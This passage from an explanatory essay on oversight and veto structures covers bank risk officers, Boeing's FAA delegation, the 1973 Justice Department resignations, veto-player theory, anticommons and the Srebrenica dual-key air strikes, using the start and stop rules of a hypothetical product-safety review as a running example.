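These differences are large, but a few unusual banks could account for them, because only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. Reporting lines were also not assigned at random. A cautious board may have given its risk officer direct access and also insisted on safer loans, and Aebi and colleagues could not statistically separate the effects of the two. They also warn that a powerful risk officer may lower profits in normal years, so benefits are easier to find in a crisis.

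They also found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some of the estimates did worse. The researchers suggest that boards had pushed managers to take risks that shareholders favoured at the time. A risk officer who reports to the board can more easily resist the chief executive, but she is no better able to stop errors by the board, which is now her superior.

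The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and the committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. It found that risk fell in general after the law passed, but that neither the committee nor the officer caused a reduction. There was weak evidence that having a risk officer increased risk.

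A later version followed the banks until 2018. The researchers' summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), reports 120 versions of the analysis, using several measures of risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the rest. Chance alone could produce about that many favourable results.

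The study shows that requiring a bank to create the post did little. It is weaker evidence about reporting lines, because the researchers could not tell from public filings who each officer really reported to. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires one may also give her little power. Ellul and Yerramilli scored 74 large banks on the strength and independence of their risk management and found that those with higher scores took less risk. But Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks which hired a chief risk officer between 1995 and 2010 went on to use riskier derivatives. They attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks. Overall, the evidence favours giving the officer real independence rather than just a title, but it does not establish how much the reporting line contributes.

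### Boeing employees who signed for the regulator

A new airliner needs approval from both its maker and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA lacks the staff to check every part, and it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees under a programme that Congress requires. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" judged for the FAA whether a design met the agency's rules, so Boeing employees gave the regulator's approval for the items they handled.

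Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Transportation Committee's majority staff investigated for 18 months. In its announcement of the final report (2020), the committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

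Business Jet Traveler summarises several cases in which representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In one, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. The committee also published a Boeing survey from that year, in which 39% of the representatives who replied perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Their fear is understandable, since Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

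The FAA's own staff had a similar difficulty. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), House investigators found that the agency's managers had overruled its technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The experts did not work for Boeing, but their managers gave way to it, and the experts could only advise.

It is less clear whether independent certifiers would have prevented the crashes. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator, but the rules did not require Boeing to share that result. A government certifier would have relied on the same guidelines and on Boeing's data. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and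 that delegation should continue. The FAA told AirlineGeeks that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", while the House committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, complained to reporters that the 737 MAX was "compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America.

Congress passed a law in December 2020 that kept delegation but reduced manufacturers' control over the people they choose for this work. The FAA must approve those people, and manufacturers may not interfere with them.

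### The resignations of October 1973

Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, had subpoenaed recordings of President Nixon's conversations. On Saturday 20 October 1973, Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Cox. Nixon needed someone at the Justice Department to do it because the department's regulations gave that power to the attorney general and allowed dismissal only for extraordinary improprieties. Richardson had promised the Senate before his confirmation that he would protect Cox's independence.

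Richardson refused and resigned. According to ABA Journal's *October 20, 1973*, his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, did the same. The task then fell to the third-ranking official, Robert Bork, who dismissed Cox that evening. Bork meant to resign as well, but Richardson and Ruckelshaus persuaded him to stay for the good of the department.

Each refusal delayed the order by only hours, and neither stopped it. The refusals were public, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *After Yates firing, Nixon's Saturday Night Massacre is recalled* describes the outrage and calls for impeachment that followed. Within two weeks the House had begun impeachment proceedings and the department had a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. In November a federal judge ruled Cox's dismissal illegal. In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to hand over the recordings, and he announced his resignation on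 8 August.

Nixon could replace a keyholder who refused him, but not Congress, the courts or the newspapers. A safety chief who resigns quietly under a confidentiality agreement gives outsiders like these no reason to act, and her successor may approve the product the following week.

Nixon also agreed not to remove Jaworski without the support of the leaders of both parties in Congress and the senior members of the two judiciary committees. The agreement removed the dependence on the president that had defeated Richardson, without giving Congress any say over the investigation itself.

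### Who held each tie

The table names who controlled each tie in these cases. The rows for banks describe the usual pattern.

| Keyholder | Appointment | Pay | Removal | Instruction | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin's five signing validators | Sky Mavis, for four | Does not apply | Sky Mavis, for four | Sky Mavis, for all five | Played no part |
| Bank risk officer under the chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive | Bank staff |
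| Bank risk officer under the board | Board | Board | Board | Board | Bank staff |
| Head of internal audit | Board committee | Board committee | Board committee | Board committee | Bank staff and the auditors' own tests |
| Boeing's representatives before 2020 | Boeing, under FAA oversight | Boeing | Boeing | FAA on certification, Boeing otherwise | Boeing |
| Attorney general, 1973 | President, with the Senate's consent | Congress | President | President, within the law | His own knowledge of the case |

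Having a bank's risk officer report to the board instead of the chief executive changes four of the columns but not the fifth, because the people who measure the bank's risks still work for the chief executive. The risk officer therefore needs her own staff or the right to question the chief executive's staff.

Cutting every tie between a keyholder and the superior also has drawbacks. After Watergate, Congress passed a law under which judges chose independent counsels to investigate senior officials, and the attorney general could remove one only for good cause. Critics came to think these counsels could pursue a target for years unchecked, and Congress let the law expire in 1999.

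## Veto players and gridlock

A keyholder whom nobody can dismiss, pay or instruct can refuse for her own reasons. If a company has five such keyholders and they want different things, it may be unable to change anything, including rules that most of the keyholders dislike. Political scientists have studied this problem in countries where a new law needs the consent of several independent bodies.

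In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) called anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo a "veto player". The United States has three, because a new law normally needs approval from the House, the Senate and the president. In a coalition government, each party may be a veto player. Where one party governs alone with a majority, as often happens in Britain, there is only one.

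The theory starts from the status quo, which is the policy already in force, and the policy each veto player most prefers. The winset is the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo, and if it is empty, the status quo stays in place.

### A testing rule on a line

Suppose a company tests every new product for 5 weeks before selling it, and several managers must all agree to change that rule. Each manager has a preferred number of weeks and supports any change that brings the rule closer to it. The head of engineering prefers 7 weeks, so she accepts any length between 5 and 9 weeks, because 9 is as far from 7 as 5 is. In general, if the status quo is q, a manager who prefers x accepts anything between q and 2x − q. The head of safety prefers 9 weeks, so he or she accepts any length between 5 and 13 weeks. Both would therefore accept any length between 5 and 9 weeks.

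The table shows what happens if the company gives a third manager a veto.

| Third manager prefers | She accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 |
| 8 weeks | 5 to 11 | 5 to 9 |
| 4 weeks | 3 to 5 | Nothing except the present 5 |

Giving a veto to a third manager who prefers 6 weeks halves the room for change, and giving it to one who prefers 4 causes deadlock. A third manager who prefers 8 has no effect, because she likes every change that the other two like. Tsebelis calls this absorption. The company could give vetoes to ten more managers who prefer between 7 and 9 weeks without making the rule any harder to change.

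The number of vetoes therefore matters less than how far apart the veto holders' preferences are. Two managers block every change when the current rule lies between their preferred lengths, since any move towards one preference is a move away from the other. If the current rule were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 weeks, managers who prefer 7 and 9 weeks would be deadlocked 20% of the time, and managers who prefer 4 and 9 weeks would be deadlocked half the time. When the current rule is not between their preferences, only the manager whose preference is closest to it limits how far it can move.

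Most decisions involve more than one issue. If the rule also fixed how many outside testers the company hires, each manager's preference would be a point on a map, and she would accept any point inside the circle that is centred on her preference and passes through the status quo. The winset is the area where all the circles overlap. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) proves that absorption still holds with more than one issue. A line halfway between the status quo and a proposal, at right angles to the segment joining them, separates the managers who prefer the proposal from those who prefer the status quo. If three managers' preferences are all on the proposal's side, so is every point in the triangle between them. A fourth manager whose preference is inside that triangle therefore supports any proposal the other three support.

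A veto player can also be a group that votes by majority, in which case no single member can block a change. For years the governments of the European Community normally decided unanimously, so each had a veto. In 1987 the Single European Act brought in voting by large majorities instead. Hundreds of laws followed, and the Community completed its single market within five years. Tsebelis credits the new voting rule. The rule probably helped a great deal, but the same governments had just signed a treaty committing themselves to the market, so they presumably already wanted many of those laws.

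### The advantage of making the proposal

The winset shows which changes are possible, but which one happens can depend on who makes the proposal. Suppose the heads of engineering and safety are the only veto players, and one of them can make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. The head of engineering would propose 7 weeks. The head of safety would propose just under 9, and her colleague would accept because that is still slightly better than 5.

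If a third manager who prefers 6 weeks also has a veto, the proposer's advantage shrinks, because the result must lie between 5 and 7 weeks. If the third manager prefers 4 weeks, the advantage disappears. Tsebelis (2002) concludes more generally in *Veto Players* that the harder it is to change the status quo, the less it matters who makes the proposals.

He thinks the names "presidential" and "parliamentary" are misleading, because in a presidential system the legislature writes the laws and the president mostly accepts or vetoes them, while in a parliamentary system the government writes the laws and parliament usually passes them. In the 1990s President Clinton's administration drafted a plan to reform American health care, but committees in Congress proposed so many contradictory changes that the project collapsed.

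A safety reviewer who can only approve or refuse is in the president's position. If she wants 9 weeks of testing and the head of engineering proposes 7, she will probably accept 7, because refusing leaves the company with 5. If she could make approval conditional on extra tests, she would gain some of the proposer's advantage.

### Counting labour laws

The best-known test of the theory is Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999). He collected laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. He found, as he expected, that governments passed fewer significant laws when their parties were further apart ideologically, and more when they lasted longer or differed more from the previous government.

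Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that the effect of ideological division was small and fragile. The most ideologically divided government passed about one labour law fewer, on average, than a single-party government. That is not trivial, since the original study covered only 75 significant laws, about five per country. But the result depended heavily on four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and Britain, three of which lasted very long and so had more time to pass laws. Without those four, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

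Later studies differ on how much veto players limit lawmaking. Michael Becher found that they limited what ministers could do to reform labour markets in 20 democracies between 1973 and 2000. Richard Conley and Marija Bekafigo found that they had only a marginal effect on significant bills in Ireland between 1949 and 2000. Bernhard Boockmann found no support for such an effect when he studied how 17 democracies ratified 52 international labour conventions.

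The largest test is *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017). They read more than 1,000 country reports written for businesses and compiled about 5,600 important reforms to social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. Governments introduced more reforms when the economy was doing badly and when their views were further from existing policy. Across all governments, ideological distance between the parties made no reliable difference to the number of reforms.

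Ideological distance between the governing parties did reduce reform in coalitions that would have lost their majority if any party had left. In those coalitions, every party clearly has a veto. Other coalitions include a party whose votes they don't need, and its partners can outvote it. Minority governments depend on opposition parties, which may therefore also have a veto. Tsebelis had counted every governing party as a veto player in all three situations, arguing that ignoring a partner is politically damaging and that minority governments control the agenda well enough to get their way.

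The result suggests that the theory's logic is sound but Tsebelis counted the wrong parties. Splitting the governments into types gives the theory extra chances to succeed, so some caution is warranted. But the political scientist Kaare Strøm had questioned years earlier whether unneeded parties have vetoes, so Angelova and colleagues did not invent the distinction to save the theory.

### Who has a veto, and what do they want?

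Analysts can often find a veto player after the fact. David Mayhew found in 1991 that the United States passed about as many important laws when one party controlled Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. Tsebelis explains this by the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. The minority party usually had enough seats to do this, so it had a veto even when the other party controlled both Congress and the presidency. This explanation is plausible, but it was not obvious from the constitution, which lets the Senate pass bills by a simple majority.

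Ganghof gives the example of a single-party British government that made concessions on its pension plans after strong opposition. The researcher Giuliano Bonoli explained this by treating parts of the government as separate veto players. Ganghof suggests that ministers may simply have learned that the original plan would be more damaging, economically or electorally, than they had thought. If a researcher can divide or combine groups as needed, some explanation based on vetoes will always fit.

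Preferences are just as hard to identify. In his study of labour laws, Tsebelis relied mainly on experts' ratings of parties on a general left–right scale, which only roughly indicates a party's views on issues such as overtime. Ganghof argues that if the test had failed, researchers would have blamed the ratings instead of the theory, so its success does little to confirm the theory. That seems a little too strict, because random errors in the ratings would usually hide a real effect. Finding an effect despite them is some evidence for the theory, but it is weak because it rests on four unusual governments.

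Tsebelis also assumes that a veto player accepts any improvement, however small. Ganghof and Thomas Bräuninger replace this assumption with a sacrifice ratio, which compares the greatest distance a player will accept between a new policy and the player's ideal with the status quo's distance from that ideal. The ratio is always 1 for Tsebelis's players.

Suppose the status quo is 5, the government prefers 6, and an opposition party with a veto prefers 9. With a ratio of 1, the opposition accepts 6. But voters may reward the government for passing a change, so the opposition may demand a larger concession. If its ratio is 0.6, it accepts only policies within 2.4 (0.6 × 4) of its ideal, so the government must offer at least 6.6. If the ratio is 0.4, the opposition insists on at least 7.4. The government would accept no more than 7, so nothing changes, even though both sides prefer 6 to 5. Similarly,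 an executive competing with a colleague for promotion may block the colleague's good proposal because its success would help the colleague.

A small party may also break a deadlock by accepting a policy it dislikes to stay in government. A party that prefers 4 would otherwise refuse any increase from 5. With a sacrifice ratio of 1.5, it accepts policies up to 1.5 times as far from its ideal as the current one, which means anything up to 5.5. Side payments, which Tsebelis leaves out, can have the same effect. The manager who prefers 4 weeks of testing might accept 7 if the others support her budget. People who care most about different issues can make many such trades, so a company with several vetoes may be less deadlocked than a map of its managers' preferences suggests.

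### What many vetoes cost

In 1988 the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described the "joint-decision trap". Governments fall into it when they must decide together, need unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement, and are bound by the old policy until they agree on a new one. The old policy may have suited everyone at first, but it fits less well as circumstances change, and those that still gain from it can block a replacement. The trap is hard to escape by changing the voting rule, because that needs the consent of governments that would lose their vetoes.

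Scharpf's main European example was the Community's farm policy, which guaranteed farmers high prices and led to large unsold surpluses. Countries whose farmers benefited had little reason to accept lower prices. But the trap was not permanent, and in 1992 the governments cut the guaranteed prices and compensated farmers with direct payments, a kind of side payment that Tsebelis's model leaves out.

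The American law professor Michael Heller found a similar problem in Moscow after the fall of communism. Many shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Public bodies and other groups held separate rights over each shop, such as the right to lease it, to occupy it or to collect the income, so a tenant needed approval from several of them, any of which could refuse. In a 1998 article Heller called this the tragedy of the anticommons, in which people underuse a property because too many of them can keep others out. It is the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared pasture because nobody can keep others off it.

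The economists James Buchanan and Yong Yoon later worked out why this can leave even the people who hold the vetoes worse off. Suppose 100 traders each want a stall, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from nothing to €100 a day. A single owner earns the most, €2,500 a day, by charging €50 and renting out 50 stalls. If each trader needs permission from several owners who set their fees independently, the results are as follows.

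| Owners who must all agree | Fee each charges | Total fee | Stalls rented | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €50 | €50 | 50 | €2,500 |
| 2 | €33 | €67 | 33 | €2,222 |
| 4 | €20 | €80 | 20 | €1,600 |

When several owners each charge a trader a fee, each raises his own without counting the income that the others lose if the trader gives up. Reviewers can add conditions in the same way. If four departments each ask for one more reasonable test, together they may make a worthwhile project too slow or expensive to pursue, even though none of them wanted to stop it.

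Anticommons are less common than the theory might suggest. Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in 1998 that overlapping patents could hold back medical research. But John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed academic biomedical researchers a few years later and found that hardly any had abandoned or delayed a project because of someone else's patent. Many researchers did not check whether patents covered their work, so the owners' formal power to stop them had little effect.

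Under the *liberum veto*, any deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, could end a session by objecting, which also cancelled everything the session had already agreed. About a third of the roughly 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws. In the 30-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any. If each of 170 deputies independently has a 1% chance of objecting, there is an 82% chance that at least one will object.

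Foreign governments found that they could paralyse the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth by bribing a single deputy to use his veto in the Sejm, its parliament. Russia and Prussia agreed in 1764 to preserve the system. The Commonwealth abolished the veto in 1791, but its neighbours had divided up the last of its territory by 1795. The rule was not the only cause, since the Sejm had sought unanimity long before 1652, when a deputy is usually said to have first used the veto to break up a session. Lone objectors had normally given way, and the veto became ruinous once powerful nobles and foreign rulers were willing to pay deputies to hold out.

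When vetoes block a decision, someone else may make it. Tsebelis argues that judges have more freedom in countries with many veto players because legislators can rarely agree to overrule them. His examples include the US Supreme Court's decisions on school segregation and abortion, and the European Court of Justice, which did much to integrate Europe while governments had to agree unanimously. In a company with too many keyholders, employees might similarly interpret the rules for themselves.

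### Making promises credible

A policy's main advantage can also be that it is hard to change. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why a government may be better off if it cannot reverse its policies. Suppose it promises low taxes to a firm that is thinking of building a factory. Once the factory exists, the government gains by raising the tax. The firm can foresee this and may decide not to build. If raising the tax requires the consent of several bodies, at least one of which will probably refuse, the firm has more reason to believe the promise. In 2000 Witold Henisz found that growth and investment were higher in countries whose political systems made it hard to change economic rules.

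Vetoes protect bad policies as well as good ones. Daniel Treisman studied 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s and found that federal countries, which tend to have many veto players, kept their existing inflation patterns, low in rich countries and high in developing ones. Robert Franzese similarly found that governments with many veto players kept their existing budget deficits, whether large, as in Italy, or small, as in Switzerland. Tsebelis takes no side on whether stability is good, since people's support for vetoes will depend on whether they like the status quo.

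An organisation can require more vetoes for some decisions than for others. In the United States, the Federal Reserve sets interest rates alone, while ordinary laws need the agreement of three veto players. A company could let one manager decide most matters but require several people to agree before it weakens a safety rule. Customers would have more reason to trust the rule, but the company would find it harder to correct one that turned out to be pointless.

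### When keyholders disagree about facts

So far we have assumed that each keyholder has a fixed preference, and considered only whether these preferences overlap. Ganghof points out that people rarely value a policy for its own sake. They have goals, and beliefs about which policies will achieve them, so new evidence can change which policies they prefer.

Suppose the company's managers all want the shortest testing period that catches nearly every dangerous defect. The head of safety thinks this takes 9 weeks and the head of sales thinks 4 is enough, so the period stays at the current 5. They then check the records of 200 earlier products and find that serious defects often appeared in the seventh week but almost never after the eighth. Both now prefer 8 weeks, and neither has had to concede anything. If the head of sales had instead been willing to accept more injuries in exchange for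 earlier sales, the records would not have changed her preference.

Absorption also matters less when the disagreement is about facts. A manager who prefers 8 weeks adds nothing as a veto player if her colleagues prefer 7 and 9, but she may have seen a test result that they have not, so excluding her could leave their mistakes uncorrected. Compromise also makes less sense in these disagreements. If one keyholder thinks a battery will catch fire and another is sure it won't, they should test the battery rather than agree to sell half as many.

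Ganghof gives tax policy as an example. After the United States cut its top tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed. Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand, which did not generally favour tax cuts for the rich, cut rates about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government did in Britain. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that countries with more than one veto player made smaller cuts. Ganghof argues that finance ministers of all parties had changed their minds about what high tax rates would do, and that vetoes mattered little once they agreed. Australia's Senate, for instance, could have blocked the cuts but did not.

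Keyholders with different jobs may disagree even when they share goals and have good evidence. German politicians and constitutional judges both accept the principle of taxing different kinds of income equally. But politicians also have to raise revenue and win elections, so they usually favour exceptions, while the court considers what is legally defensible. The court has therefore become an important veto player in German tax policy.

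People can also disguise a conflict of interests as a disagreement about facts, sometimes without realising it. Ganghof cites the psychologist Ziva Kunda's research on motivated reasoning, which found that people who want to reach a conclusion tend to search for and weigh evidence in ways that support it. A company can guard against this by asking each keyholder, before a test begins, which result would change her mind. If no result would, she probably disagrees about goals, and the company will have to bargain with her or overrule her.

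## What happens when keyholders disagree

Testing and bargaining do not settle every disagreement. When they fail, the outcome depends on who may start an action, who may stop one already under way, and what happens if nobody uses either power.

### Starting and stopping

For starting an action, "all must approve" and "any one may block" are the same rule, since one refusal is enough to prevent it. They differ once the action is under way, because it continues without further approvals. A medicine stays on sale without the committee approving it again, and a member who changes her mind cannot stop the sale unless a separate rule lets her. The table gives a real example of each combination of starting and stopping rules.

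| | Any one may stop it | All must agree to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may start it | An edit to Wikipedia, which any other editor can undo | The return of United Nations sanctions on Iran |
| All must agree to start it | A job in most American states, which either the employer or the worker can end | United Nations sanctions on Iraq from 1990 |

After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq with no end date. Any of the five permanent members could have vetoed the sanctions, and once they were in place, any of the five could veto lifting them. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to relax the sanctions, but most stayed in force until 2003 because the United States and Britain did not agree.

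The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran made the return of sanctions the default if the UN Security Council disagreed. Any government taking part could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a decision any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany reported a breach in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed that the step was valid.

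A company that requires everyone's approval to release a product usually does so out of caution. If it also requires everyone's approval to withdraw it, one keyholder can keep a dangerous product on sale. In the company with 1,000 proposals, the two-key rule puts 4 unsafe and 729 safe products on the market. Suppose both reviewers look at every product again a year later, with new evidence from customers, and are as accurate as before.

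| Who can withdraw a product | Unsafe products withdrawn | Safe products withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 2.6 of 4 | 7 of 729 |
| Either may | 3.8 of 4 | 139 of 729 |

Halt-by-any removes about one more unsafe product and 131 more safe ones, so it is worthwhile only if leaving an unsafe product on sale is about 100 times as harmful as withdrawing a safe one. The ratio is high because the first review already removed most of the unsafe products, so most alarms about the remaining products are false.

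A mistaken week-long pause does far less harm than a mistaken withdrawal, so a company can sensibly let any one keyholder pause sales and require more agreement to end them permanently. It must then decide how a pause ends. If sales resume only when everyone agrees, any one keyholder can turn a pause into a withdrawal by refusing. If they resume automatically after a week, colleagues who want to keep selling only need to wait.

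Some actions can't be stopped, such as a missile launch once enough crews have voted for it. Others can be only partly reversed. For example, a company can stop selling a faulty heater in a day, but the heaters it has sold stay in people's homes until the owners return them.

### How a bad default helps the proposer

When keyholders cannot agree, the default outcome takes effect, and what they expect it to be affects what they accept beforehand. In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed a school board that wants to spend as much as possible but needs the voters' consent. The board makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If the voters reject it, spending falls to a level set in advance by law.

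Suppose the deciding voter wants the schools to spend $5 million and likes other amounts less the further they are from that. If the default is q million dollars, with q below 5, he accepts anything up to 10 − q. The winset limits in the testing example follow from the same reasoning.

| Default spending | Most the voter will accept |
|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million |
| $4 million | $6 million |
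| $2 million | $8 million |
| Nothing | $10 million |

The worse the default is for the voter, the more the board can get. If the board asks for the most it can get, the voter is no better off than with no agreement.

Romer and Rosenthal looked for this effect in Oregon, where the default was an old tax limit that in some districts was too low to keep the schools open. They found signs that school boards obtained larger budgets than the voters would have chosen. In 1987 Oregon's voters changed the default so that a district whose budget failed could raise as much as it had the year before. This protected the schools from closure, which had been the boards' best threat.

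A safety reviewer can face the same kind of threat. Suppose a product on sale has a known fault, and the head of engineering proposes a little-tested update to fix it. If refusing the update would keep the faulty version on sale, the head of safety may approve an update that she would never have accepted for a new product. The head of engineering gains if the proposal arrives too late for anyone to prepare an alternative. The company can prevent this by suspending sales until the two agree, which gives both a reason to hurry.

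A default outcome that everyone dislikes does not guarantee agreement. In 2011 the US Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts meant to be so unpopular that a bipartisan committee would have to find an alternative. The committee failed to agree on one, and the cuts began in 2013.

### Two keys for air strikes in Bosnia

Doing nothing is unsafe if a dangerous process is already running or if somebody else will act while the keyholders hesitate, yet keyholders often assume it is the safe default. Both conditions held in Bosnia during the war that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia.

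In 1993 the Security Council declared six "safe areas" in Bosnia, including Srebrenica, a mainly Muslim town surrounded by Bosnian Serb forces. The United Nations had lightly armed peacekeepers on the ground, and NATO had aircraft. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999), Kofi Annan's investigation of the town's fall, describes how they came to share control of air strikes. Some NATO governments wanted NATO to choose when to bomb, while UN officials feared that the Serbs would retaliate against the peacekeepers. In August 1993 they settled on a "dual key". NATO would carry out air strikes only if its regional commander and the commander of the UN force both agreed, and each needed authority from his own organisation.

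Both organisations later held up attacks. In March 1994 French peacekeepers under fire asked for air support, but approval took so long that none came. A month later, after a Serb missile brought down a NATO aircraft, NATO's commander refused to attack any more tanks or similar battlefield targets. In May 1995 both keyholders approved strikes on ammunition bunkers. The Serbs responded by taking several hundred UN personnel hostage and handcuffing some of them to possible targets. Senior UN officials then became even more reluctant to use air power.

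### Srebrenica, 6–11 July 1995

The Serbs attacked Srebrenica on 6 July. A Dutch battalion of peacekeepers was defending it, and their commander could ask for close air support, in which aircraft protect troops under attack. His request had to pass through UN headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb before it reached NATO. In Zagreb, the French general Bernard Janvier commanded the UN force and advised Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's special representative, who had the authority to approve the request.

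| Request | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| 6 July | Tuzla approved it. The chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged it because he thought Janvier allowed air power only as a last resort. |
| 8 July | Sarajevo discouraged it again, and the Serbs overran a Dutch observation post. |
| 10 July, evening | Tuzla and Sarajevo approved it. Aircraft could have come within an hour, but Janvier put off the decision because it was getting dark and they might hit their own side. |
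| 11 July, morning | It took hours to reach Zagreb. Akashi approved it at 12:17. |

On the last morning, the Dutch soldiers sat in their bunkers expecting large air strikes at about seven o'clock, while their superiors waited for them to report a new attack. Accounts differ on why the soldiers' request then took so long. A staff officer may have thought it incomplete or on the wrong form, or the fax line may have been down. Meanwhile the aircraft, which had been in the air since six, returned to Italy to refuel.

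A Serb flag was flying over Srebrenica by 14:07. About half an hour later, two aircraft dropped two bombs. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees if the attacks continued. The Dutch defence minister asked Akashi to call off the attacks, and he did. Over the next few days, Serb forces killed thousands of men and boys. In 1999 the Red Cross still listed 7,336 people from Srebrenica as missing.

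According to RFE/RL, David Harland, who wrote the report, said that Janvier had turned down at least five requests. The report counts at least three and possibly five, and says that staff officers below Janvier discouraged the early ones. Janvier and Akashi did not learn how serious the attack was until 9 July.

The arrangement formally had two keys, but requests for the UN's key had to pass through several levels, any of which could stop them. If four levels each independently let through 80% of justified requests, only 41% would get past all four. The chief of staff in Sarajevo was also guessing what Janvier would decide, so a request could fail before the person with authority had seen it.

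The inaction also changed what the Serbs did. Documents from their side suggest that the Serbs first meant to take only part of the area, then decided to take all of it after they advanced with unexpected ease and concluded that the peacekeepers would not stop them.

### The same keys in August

In the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 July 1995 from the Secretary-General* (1995), Boutros Boutros-Ghali told the Security Council that the dual-key arrangements "remain in place". But he shortened the UN's chain of approval by letting Janvier approve air strikes himself. Akashi gave Janvier the same power over close air support and let him delegate it to Rupert Smith, the British general commanding UN forces in Bosnia. NATO and UN commanders could also strike over a wider area, for as long as both thought necessary.

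On 28 August a Serb mortar shell killed 37 people at a market in Sarajevo. Janvier was away, so Smith held the UN's key. He waited for an exposed group of peacekeepers to leave Serb territory, then approved air strikes that evening without consulting his superiors, who found out six hours later. The bombing began on 30 August.

The rule for stopping had changed as well. In July both sides had to agree to start an attack but either could stop it, and the UN side had halted the attack by itself as soon as the Serbs threatened the hostages. Anyone who could frighten one keyholder could therefore end an attack. In August the strikes were to continue until both the NATO and UN commanders judged the threat to Sarajevo over, which made such threats less useful. Akashi wrote to the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, that UN officials were "not in a position to stop" the operation. The Serbs'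 military response was fairly light, although they shot down a French aircraft.

### How much the two keys explain

Annan, who had run UN peacekeeping in 1995, includes himself among the officials who were deeply reluctant to use air power. He gives four reasons, none of which was the need for NATO's approval. The officials thought bombing would make the United Nations a party to the war, disrupt aid and provoke reprisals against peacekeepers. They also feared that they might be unable to stop the air strikes after agreeing to start them.

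He puts more blame on decisions made before the requests. The Security Council had created the safe areas without the Serbs' consent and without enough troops to defend them, and UN officials had tried to stay impartial while one side was driving out civilians. The day before the town fell, the officials wrongly reported that its defenders had fired on peacekeepers. The National Security Archive, an American research organisation, likewise says Akashi and his generals insisted on neutrality from 1993 to 1995.

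At a 2015 conference, people who had been involved agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015). This can be reconciled with Annan's account, because officials who did not want air strikes needed a key to prevent them.

NATO might have bombed sooner if it had not needed the UN's approval. But several NATO governments had soldiers on the ground who could become hostages, and one of these governments asked for the attack on 11 July to stop. The two-key arrangement also did not prevent the strikes in August. By then the approval chain was shorter, fewer peacekeepers were exposed and governments had seen what happened at Srebrenica, so nobody can say how much each change mattered.

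### Stopping rights at work

Some employers let people stop an action they had no say in starting. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, which lights a lamp and calls a team leader. The line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches a set point. A mistaken pull causes almost no disruption because the team leader can cancel the halt before it takes effect.

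In a press comparison from the mid-2000s, workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. The plants differed in many ways, but Ford's workers are very unlikely to have encountered only a thousandth as many faults.

Companies in oil, chemicals and construction often give every employee stop-work authority, which lets them halt a job that looks unsafe. In a 2010 survey by the consultant Phillip Ragain and colleagues, more than 2,600 employees reported stepping in on only about 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. Some expected the other person to become defensive or thought stepping in would make no difference. The consultants sell training in how to step in, so they had an interest in finding a problem, but employees describing their own conduct are more likely to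 overstate than understate how often they speak up.

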